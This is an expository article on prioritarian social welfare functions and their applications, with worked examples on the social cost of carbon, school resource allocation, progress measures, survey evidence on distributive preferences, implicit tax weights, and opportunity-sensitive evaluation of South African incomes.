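The discount rate used to convert future money into present money can affect the social cost of carbon (SCC) more than the climate science does. William Nordhaus favoured an SCC of about $8 and Nicholas Stern one of $85, although they made similar assumptions about the climate and the damage. They differed mostly because Nordhaus discounted future losses more heavily. The standard social welfare function (SWF) in this field is discounted utilitarian, which gives less weight to people's well-being the later they live. Critics object that a person's date of birth has no moral importance.

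Prioritarians who don't discount future well-being can still give future people less weight if they are better off than people today. Climate models usually assume economic growth, so cutting emissions now means poorer people sacrifice for richer ones. In *Prioritarianism and Climate Change* (2022), the book's eighth chapter, Maddalena Ferranna and Marc Fleurbaey therefore conclude that prioritarianism tends to support weaker climate policy than undiscounted utilitarianism.

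In a simple example, one person consumes $10,000 a year today, and today's emissions will cost someone else a dollar in 100 years. The table gives the most a policymaker should ask the first person to give up to prevent that loss. The calculation assumes that well-being is the logarithm of consumption, that well-being is zero at $500 in the Atkinson SWFs, and that the discount rate is 1 per cent a year.

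| Future person's consumption | Utilitarian, discounted | Utilitarian, no discount | Atkinson, γ = 1 | Atkinson, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $0.09 | $0.25 | $0.17 | $0.12 |
| $2,000 | $1.85 | $5.00 | $10.80 | $23.35 |

Priority for the worse off lowers the figure if the future person is rich, but by less than the discount does. If she is poor, priority raises it greatly, while the discount still cuts it by nearly two-thirds. The main practical difference is that a discount gives less weight to people who live later even when they are worse off than we are.

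Ferranna and Fleurbaey add that their conclusion weakens if climate change might be catastrophic, or if the poorest people of the future would suffer most. How much a possible catastrophe matters depends on when the analyst applies g. Suppose the future person has a 95 per cent chance of consuming $40,000 and a 5 per cent chance of consuming $2,000. An undiscounted utilitarian would ask for 49 cents today. With γ = 1, EPP raises this to 70 cents, because it gives extra weight to the future person's low well-being if the catastrophe happens. EAP lowers it to 35 cents, because the future person can still expect to be better off than the person today.

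An earlier study, *Priority for the worse-off and the social cost of carbon* (Adler, Anthoff and colleagues, 2017), estimated the prioritarian SCC with RICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the world economy. It compared an undiscounted Atkinson SWF with a utilitarian SWF discounted at 1 per cent a year. With γ = 1, the prioritarian SCC was higher across most of the range tested for how quickly extra consumption loses its value. This is consistent with the chapter, which instead compares prioritarianism with undiscounted utilitarianism.

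The dollar figures depend heavily on who gives up consumption today. If Americans do, the prioritarian SCC is between $2,000 and $5,100 a tonne in 2015 dollars. It is far lower if Africans do, or if every region contributes in proportion to its consumption. A dollar means little to the average American, so it takes many of them to match the harm from a tonne of carbon. The high figure would justify a costly policy only if rich people paid for it.

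Similarly, Fleurbaey and colleagues argue that a uniform worldwide carbon tax equal to the SCC is right only if the existing distribution of resources is the best one. Otherwise, lower rates for disadvantaged people may do more good, even if the world then pays more in total to cut emissions.

Some economists defend discounting by arguing that the present generation would otherwise have to make enormous sacrifices for future generations. Adler and colleagues found that giving a little priority to the worse off also prevents this. Even when they assumed that an extra dollar is worth as much to the rich as to the poor, a γ of 0.3 was enough to avoid extreme values of the SCC. Raising γ lowers the SCC if the people who pay today are poorer than everyone in the future, but may raise it if they are rich and some future people are not.

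RICE's most important assumption here is that every region gets richer. It also assumes that everyone within a region is equally well off and that there is no uncertainty. Together, these assumptions exclude most of the cases in which prioritarians would have the strongest reasons to cut emissions.

### Dividing a school's resources

In education, people disagree about what to count even before they consider how much priority to give the worse off. Most research evaluating schools looks at opportunity, usually by testing whether pupils' results depend on family background. Ooghe (2021) argues in *Prioritarianism in education*, the working-paper version of the ninth chapter, that a prioritarian should instead count young children's attainment, meaning what each child learns.

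Ooghe adapts an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks. A teacher called Higgins has two pupils who have fallen equally far behind and would make equal progress with extra help. The first has limited ability but an advantaged family, and the second has good ability but a disadvantaged one. If Higgins gives priority to those with the worst opportunities, he must spend more time with the second child, because children from disadvantaged families do worse on average. He would then have to tell the first child's parents that their child needs the help and would benefit from it just as much, but belongs to the wrong group. If he instead gives priority according to attainment, he helps both equally.

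Ooghe's other argument is about responsibility. The usual reason for equalising opportunity is that children are not to blame for their background, but young children are not to blame for their ability or perseverance either. Once an analyst allows for everything a child cannot control, her opportunities no longer differ from her results. John Rawls agreed that talent and social position are equally arbitrary, but thought that schools should correct for social position and that the distribution of income and wealth should make up for differences in talent. Someone who accepts this division can resist Ooghe's conclusion, but would find it hard to justify to the first child's parents.

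Ooghe also does not want teachers to aim at pupils' future earnings. A school system with that aim might teach slow learners very little and leave the state to compensate them with money later. He thinks Higgins should not give one child more help on the grounds that she will have fewer family connections when she looks for a job. He thinks an education minister might reasonably do so, because she is responsible for more than schooling.

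His model follows pupils through an early and a late stage of schooling. What a pupil learns in each stage depends on ability a, background b and the resources c that the school spends on her, and her final attainment is the sum:

e = E₁(a, b, c₁) + E₂(a, b, c₂).

The school team divides a fixed budget across pupils and stages. Drawing on empirical research, Ooghe assumes that spending achieves more in the early stage, and that extra resources help disadvantaged pupils most early on but advantaged pupils most later. He also assumes that resources make up for a poor background more easily than for low ability, and that making up for low ability becomes harder with age.

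| Question | Utilitarian | Slight priority | Strong priority | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend more in the early stage? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spend more on disadvantaged pupils early? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spend more on them later? | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Spend more on them overall? | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Offset background more than ability early? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
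| Offset background more than ability later? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offset background more than ability overall? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Equally |

To "offset" background more than ability means to close a larger share of the gap caused by background than of the gap caused by ability, which does not necessarily require more money.

Utilitarians and prioritarians both favour disadvantaged pupils early on, because the pupils who are furthest behind also gain most from help. They can disagree later, when advantaged pupils may gain more. Suppose an hour of teaching would take an advantaged pupil from 60 to 63 or a disadvantaged one from 40 to 42. A utilitarian would teach the advantaged pupil. An Atkinson SWF with γ = 1 ranks the two options equally, since each pupil would gain 5 per cent, and with any higher γ it favours teaching the disadvantaged pupil.

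Leximin requires the school to bring all pupils to the same final level, so the school only has to choose how to do this with the fewest resources. Low ability is harder to make up for later, so the school addresses it first and leaves more of the work on background for the later stage. A prioritarian who gives strong priority to the worse off does the same in the early stage, but does not require the school to close every gap.

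A minister may decide differently from a school even if they share the same aims. Suppose it would be best to spend more on disadvantaged pupils and more on able ones, but the minister can see pupils' backgrounds and not their abilities. If children from advantaged families tend to have higher measured ability, background becomes a signal of ability and the two aims conflict. The minister might then give schools in poor areas no extra money per pupil, although she would favour disadvantaged pupils if she could see each child's ability.

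The findings about background rest on evidence that resources gradually stop substituting for a good home and start adding to its advantages. The findings about ability are less secure, because innate ability is hard to observe and Ooghe has no direct evidence for his assumptions about it. If it were background that became harder to make up for with age, leximin and strong priority would require the school to offset background first and ability later. The model also leaves out parents' responses. If well-off families pay for more help at home when the school shifts resources to other children, the school will close less of the gap than the model predicts.

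### An alternative to GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces in a year. It leaves out goods without a price, such as health, and doesn't show who gets the income. *Measuring Social Progress* (Decancq and Schokkaert 2021), the working-paper version of the fifth chapter, instead measures progress by the change in a country's score under an SWF. If the poorer half of a population falls from a well-being level of 10 to 8 while the richer half rises from 40 to 46, average well-being grows by 8 per cent. But under an Atkinson SWF with γ = 1, the country's score falls as much as if everyone had dropped from 20 to 19.2. Decancq and Schokkaert also plot a "growth incidence curve", which gives the change at each point of the distribution from the worst off to the best off, so readers can see where the gains and losses fell before anyone chooses γ.

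Their example is Russia from 1995 to 2005. Output fell until the financial crisis of August 1998 and then grew strongly. Adler and Norheim say the chapter applies both of the book's main ways of measuring well-being from people's preferences, the equivalence approach and von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. As in health policy, the choice of measure matters. In *Happiness, Equivalent Incomes and Respect for Individual Preferences*, an earlier study of Russian households from 1995 to 2003, Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert found that household spending, reported satisfaction and equivalent income identified different groups as the worst off. A government could therefore report progress for the worst off on one measure while a group ranked lowest by another became worse off.

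## Public support, individual responsibility and the book's reception

A government that set taxes or carbon prices by a prioritarian rule would need voters to accept the results. *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (Schokkaert and Tarroux 2021), a working-paper version of the book's tenth chapter, reviews survey and experimental findings on people's views about fair distribution.

Opinion polls show that most people want the government to reduce income differences, but prioritarians, utilitarians and supporters of maximin usually all want that. People's answers also depend on how much inequality they think there is. In surveys from the 1990s, East Germans wanted a larger reduction in pay differences than West Germans did. The two groups agreed on how much inequality would be fair, but East Germans believed that existing differences were larger.

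Researchers who want people's impartial views therefore use more artificial set-ups. In some, a participant acts as an outside observer or "social planner" and chooses how to divide money among other people, without affecting her own pay. In others, the participant chooses behind a "veil of ignorance", knowing that she will end up in one of the positions but not which one.

These set-ups produce different answers. In one questionnaire, students in most countries accepted the Pigou-Dalton principle more often as observers than behind the veil. In another, only 10 to 13 per cent of students made choices consistent with expected utility theory, on which Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism depends. His argument is about what rational people would choose, so the students' choices don't refute it, but they make it harder to present utilitarianism as something ordinary people would agree to.

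### Do people accept the axioms?

Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell asked 620 students in Germany, Sweden, Britain and Israel about an imaginary country called Alfaland. One economic programme would produce incomes of (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) and another (1, 5, 6, 10, 13). The second list differs from the first only by a transfer of one unit from the third person to the second, so anyone who applies the Pigou-Dalton principle to income must prefer it. Traub and colleagues later had students in Hannover rank twelve income distributions, with real payments depending on the rankings.

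| Principle, applied to income | Questionnaire, in numbers | Questionnaire, in words | Experiment, as planner | Experiment, behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More for someone and less for nobody is an improvement | 54% | 55% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| A transfer to a poorer person that narrows the gap is an improvement | 47% | 33% | 61.6% | 57.8% |

Nearly everyone approves of a transfer from the richest person to the poorest. People seem to object to the Alfaland transfer because it widens the gap between the poorest person and the next poorest from three units to four. Anyone who objects for this reason also rejects Separability, because the poorest person's income is the same under both programmes. Among seven distributions with the same total, the Hannover planners on average ranked (20, 25, 30, 35, 40) first and perfect equality fifth.

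All these figures concern transfers of income rather than well-being. Utilitarians would usually support the Alfaland transfer too, so students who oppose it disagree with utilitarians as much as with prioritarians. These students may still accept the Pigou-Dalton principle for well-being. If the poorest person feels worse when her neighbour moves ahead, the income transfer harms a third person, so it is not a pure transfer of well-being.

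A prioritarian could allow for this by including relative income in the measure of well-being. But then a policy that changed some people's incomes would affect almost everybody, so Separability would save analysts much less work than it was supposed to.

The results are also awkward for economists who aren't prioritarians, because the Gini index, the most familiar measure of income inequality, counts the Alfaland transfer as a reduction in inequality too. *Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?* (Aymeric and Magdalou, 2024) addresses its title question experimentally.

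### How much priority, and when

Surveys have not produced a usable figure for how much priority to give the worse off. Pirttilä and Uusitalo asked Finns whether they would support a tax on people earning over €3,300 a month to help people with less than €800, if only €25 of every €100 reached the poorer group. Other respondents considered smaller or larger losses. The answers implied a median aversion to income inequality below 0.5. At 0.5, an extra euro is worth about twice as much to someone on €800 as to someone on €3,300. When Pirttilä and Uusitalo asked people to choose between two wage distributions, the median was above 3, and at 3 the euro is worth about 70 times as much. The tax question mentioned reduced work effort and administrative costs, while the other described wage negotiations, and people may think about the two situations differently.

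Support for giving priority to the worse off is stronger in health. Survey respondents almost unanimously reject the usual practice of counting every healthy year equally. Dolan and Tsuchiya estimated an inequality aversion of 29 for differences in health between richer and poorer groups, which would give a group with a tenth less health about 21 times the weight. In a small study whose participants received more information and watched a video of the main arguments, the estimate was about 10, which would give that group about three times the weight. These estimates probably combine concern about poor health with concern about low income, so they are poor guides to γ.

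Other experiments bear on the choice between ex ante prioritarianism (EAP) and ex post prioritarianism (EPP). Andreoni and colleagues had participants share lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan households. A computer had already allocated ten tickets, say six to household A and four to household B, and the participant allocated ten more. Most gave A four and B six, so that the households had equal chances. But if they then learned that the winning ticket was one of their own ten, they tended to switch to five each.

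EAP recommends this change of mind. EPP ranks all divisions of the tickets equally, since one household gets the whole prize however the participant divides them. The experiment is still weak evidence for EAP, because in a variant with money participants seemed to follow a simpler rule of splitting equally whatever they were allocating. Schokkaert and Tarroux find the experiments on risk hard to reconcile with one another.

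Adler and Norheim point out that an ethical theory can be right even if it is unpopular. They think a prioritarian policymaker should still pay attention to the surveys, because she needs political support and because other people's judgements may improve her own. The second reason draws on John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Schokkaert and Tarroux would include the public's judgements in that process, since the intuitions of well-paid white male professors may be biased.

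Philosophers disagree about how much such evidence can show. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve used surveys about health care as the starting point for an argument against prioritarianism, and Bognar (2012), in *Empirical and Armchair Ethics*, questioned whether the findings supported their argument. The Alfaland answers seem most useful as a prompt to find out what people are objecting to, since the number who object can't show whether they have a good reason.

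### What existing taxes imply

Governments may already be following unstated principles. Saez's formula gives the best tax schedule for a given set of social weights. "Inverse optimum" researchers use it in reverse, starting with actual tax rates, the distribution of incomes and an estimate of how people respond to tax, then solving for the weights that would make the existing schedule the best one.

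The resulting weights are usually higher for people on low incomes, but a utilitarian would also choose higher weights for them. To look for prioritarianism, Tuomala and Weinzierl separated the part of each weight that reflects priority from the part that reflects the usefulness of money. They used published estimates for several developed countries to find the best-fitting combinations of β and the curvature of individual utility. A curvature of zero means an extra pound is worth the same to everyone, and the usual benchmark of 1 means utility is logarithmic. They counted only consumption above a minimum acceptable level.

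Suppose Eve has twice as much consumption above the minimum as Frank. With logarithmic utility, an extra pound is worth half as much to her as to him. If the tax system gives an extra pound for Eve 0.8 times the weight of one for Frank, it must give a unit of her utility 1.6 times the weight of a unit of his, which is the opposite of prioritarianism. One could describe this tax system as prioritarian only if the curvature of the utility function were below about 0.32.

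Tuomala and Weinzierl found the same problem in actual tax systems. In Finland, the social weights stay too high too far up the income scale, and β is positive only when the curvature is far below 1. In the United States, β is negative for almost all values of the curvature, so the best-fitting rule gives more weight to people with higher utility. The pattern was similar in nearly all the other countries they examined, although earlier studies of Norway and India had inferred a strong aversion to inequality.

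This is good evidence that existing taxes don't look prioritarian, but weaker evidence about what governments value. The method assumes that a government chose its tax schedule because it was the best available. Lobbying by rich taxpayers, or an exaggerated fear that high taxes discourage work, could produce the same pattern. Tuomala and Weinzierl want future studies to distinguish the effects of taxes from those of other policies, such as medical insurance. They suggest that governments may care a lot about the worst off and much less about redistribution among everyone else. That view is closer to Crisp's sufficientism than to either of the book's standard formulas.

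Weinzierl has also asked Americans directly. In a 2014 study, he offered them a utilitarian tax policy and one based on equal sacrifice, John Stuart Mill's principle that everyone should lose the same amount of utility in tax. If utility is logarithmic, a tax at rate t costs someone with income y

log(y) − log(y(1 − t)) = −log(1 − t),

which doesn't depend on y, so equal sacrifice requires the same tax rate for everyone. A majority preferred this to the utilitarian policy, and a prioritarian policy would have redistributed even more. But Schokkaert and Tarroux add that a mixed policy, which gave equal sacrifice a weight of only 0.2, was more popular still. Many respondents therefore seem willing to accept a good deal of redistribution as long as it isn't the only aim.

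French respondents differed in a study by Tarroux. They first ranked distributions of final income and then learned the average tax rates that would produce them. Most changed their minds and chose a progressive tax. A social welfare function can't represent this preference directly, because it ranks policies only by how well off people end up.

### Effort and circumstances

Almost every study in the field finds that people care about why someone is poor. In an experiment by Almås and colleagues, participants could redistribute $6 between two online workers, one of whom had received all of it. When luck had decided who got the money, about 80 per cent of Norwegians and 55 per cent of Americans split it equally. When the more productive worker had received it, only 35 per cent of Norwegians did, and more of them left her with $4. In a survey experiment with 573 people, Cabeza and co-authors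 found that participants became more altruistic when they learned that the other person had made a great effort, and less so when they learned that the person had been lucky.

A prioritarian social welfare function treats a person who is badly off because of childhood poverty the same as one who is equally badly off because she chose to work little. In *Prioritarianism and Equality of Opportunity*, a preprint of the book's eleventh chapter, Brunori, Ferreira and Peragine (2021) try to combine priority for the worse off with two principles about responsibility. The principle of compensation requires society to make up for circumstances that people can't control, such as race and parents' education. The principle of reward requires society to respect differences that result from effort.

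Brunori and colleagues call people with the same circumstances a "type". Suppose there are two types with two people in each, and these are their levels of well-being:

| Type | Low effort | High effort | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| Disadvantaged | 4 | 10 | 7 |

Suppose half a unit is transferred from the advantaged person at 8 to the disadvantaged person at 10. Under the Pigou-Dalton principle, this is a change for the worse, because the recipient is already better off than the giver. But it narrows the gap between the types, so someone who wants to compensate for circumstances should approve. If the two people instead swap levels, anonymity requires indifference, but the types' averages become 15 and 6, which increases the inequality between them.

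Rewarding effort also conflicts with the Pigou-Dalton principle, which favours a transfer from the advantaged person at 20 to the advantaged person at 8, even though they differ only in effort. Under the strictest version of the reward principle, that transfer is not an improvement.

Brunori and colleagues resolve these conflicts by limiting the two axioms. Anonymity applies to people within a type, and to the types as whole groups, but no longer to every pair of people in society. Pigou-Dalton applies to net transfers between types, so moving well-being from a better-off type to a worse-off one is an improvement, regardless of which members give and receive. Brunori and colleagues also replace Separability with a requirement to add up well-being within each type and then across types.

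The new SWF is a sum of gᵢ(w), with a different function gᵢ for each type i and a steeper one for worse-off types. Brunori and colleagues consider three positions on inequality within a type: ignoring it, disliking it, and taking no view. If one ignores such inequality and gives the disadvantaged type twice the weight of the advantaged one, the four people above score 2 × 14 + 28 = 56. The half-unit transfer raises the score to 56.5.

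This compromise has a serious drawback. The function for a worse-off type must be steeper at every level of well-being than the function for a better-off type. A small gain for a very prosperous person from the disadvantaged type therefore counts for more than the same gain for a destitute person from the advantaged type, which is far from giving priority to the worse off, at least as Parfit understood it.

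This applies when society compensates people for the prospects of their type. Brunori and colleagues also consider compensation between people who have made the same effort, which requires different amendments and can lead to different policies. They acknowledge a more basic objection, that effort may result from genes and upbringing. Someone who believes this about all effort has no reason to treat inequality within a type differently from inequality between types, and returns to ordinary prioritarianism. Ooghe uses a similar argument about young children. Adler and Norheim accept that responsibility may be relevant in some areas of policy and not in others.

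### South Africa, 2008 to 2017

Brunori and colleagues apply their criteria to five rounds of a South African household survey, using income in place of well-being. An algorithm divided adults into five types based on the circumstances that best predicted income. "Coloured" is an official South African category, mainly for people of mixed ancestry. Incomes are per person per month, in 2015 rand.

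| Type | Share in 2008 | Income in 2008 | Income in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| African or Coloured, father with little education | 53.6% | 1,510 | 2,164 |
| African, better-educated father in a lower-ranked job | 22.8% | 2,278 | 3,658 |
| Coloured, better-educated father in a lower-ranked job | 3.3% | 3,731 | 4,723 |
| African or Coloured, better-educated father in a higher-ranked job | 5.5% | 4,724 | 8,364 |
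| White or Asian/Indian | 14.8% | 11,867 | 12,218 |

They compare years without choosing a γ. For each year, they add up incomes starting with the poorest person. If the running total is higher at every point in one year than in another, every prioritarian SWF ranks that year higher. By this test, 2012 was better than 2008, and both 2014/15 and 2017 were better than 2012. The test could not rank 2017 against 2014/15, so their ranking depends on the choice of SWF.

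Six further tests used different combinations of the compensation and reward principles. All six ranked 2017 above 2008, and no two ranked any pair of years in opposite order. The tests that made no assumption about how to weigh inequality within groups left more pairs unranked, because they require agreement among a wider range of SWFs.

This agreement offers limited reassurance, because most theories of justice would approve of the income changes between 2008 and 2017. Average income rose in all five types, by 43 per cent in the poorest and 3 per cent in the richest. A harder test would be a period in which poor people from advantaged backgrounds lost income while richer people from disadvantaged backgrounds gained it.

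The figures also come from people first surveyed in 2008, whose average age rose from 39 to 43, so they don't describe the whole country's progress. Brunori and colleagues measure effort by a person's income rank within her type, so luck and any circumstances missing from the data count as effort.

### Reviews and official use

Kaushik Basu, an economist at Cornell University, reviewed the book in the *Journal of Economic Literature*. He called the two opening chapters a "masterly survey" and thought the chapters on education and health would interest policymakers as well as economic theorists. Stefano Solari, in *History of Economic Thought and Policy*, called the book "a good reference book", especially for postgraduate students and scholars of policy design. Cambridge University Press chose these remarks for its page advertising the book, so they are a poor guide to what reviewers disliked.

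The book itself contains some of the sharpest criticism. Besides discussing the evidence on public opinion and existing taxes, Tuomala and Weinzierl complain that tax theorists sometimes use prioritarian formulas without justifying the choice. They list five authoritative books on optimal taxation, one of them by Tuomala, and none has an index entry for prioritarianism.

Adler and Norheim wrote in 2022 that prioritarianism had not yet influenced government practice the way other economic ideas had. The closest precedents they cite are in health. In 2014, after more than 70 low- and middle-income countries had asked for support, a World Health Organization consultative group published advice on expanding health coverage. The group recommended giving priority to the worse off, alongside cost-effectiveness and protection from financial risk. It gave a prioritarian justification and told governments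 to consider how badly off people would be over their whole lives. But it did not propose a formula, so a health ministry following the advice would still have to decide how much extra value to place on treating the worse off.

Norway and the Netherlands consider the severity of patients' illness when deciding which treatments to fund. This gives weight to people in worse health, but it leaves out income and the distribution of costs. The Dutch have used "proportional shortfall", the share of a patient's remaining healthy years that an illness would take away. An 80-year-old who would lose five of her ten remaining healthy years has a shortfall of 50 per cent, while a 20-year-old who would lose 20 of 60 has one of 33 per cent. The older patient's illness therefore counts as more severe, although without treatment the younger one would have 25 fewer healthy years over her lifetime.

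Governments have also weighted costs and benefits by income, which is easier to mistake for prioritarianism. In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget allowed federal agencies to do this when analysing regulations. Its suggested weights made a dollar count about 2.6 times as much for someone on $30,000 as for someone on $60,000, on the grounds that money is more useful to people who have less of it. A utilitarian could accept those weights in full, but a prioritarian would want to give worse-off people even more weight. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025.
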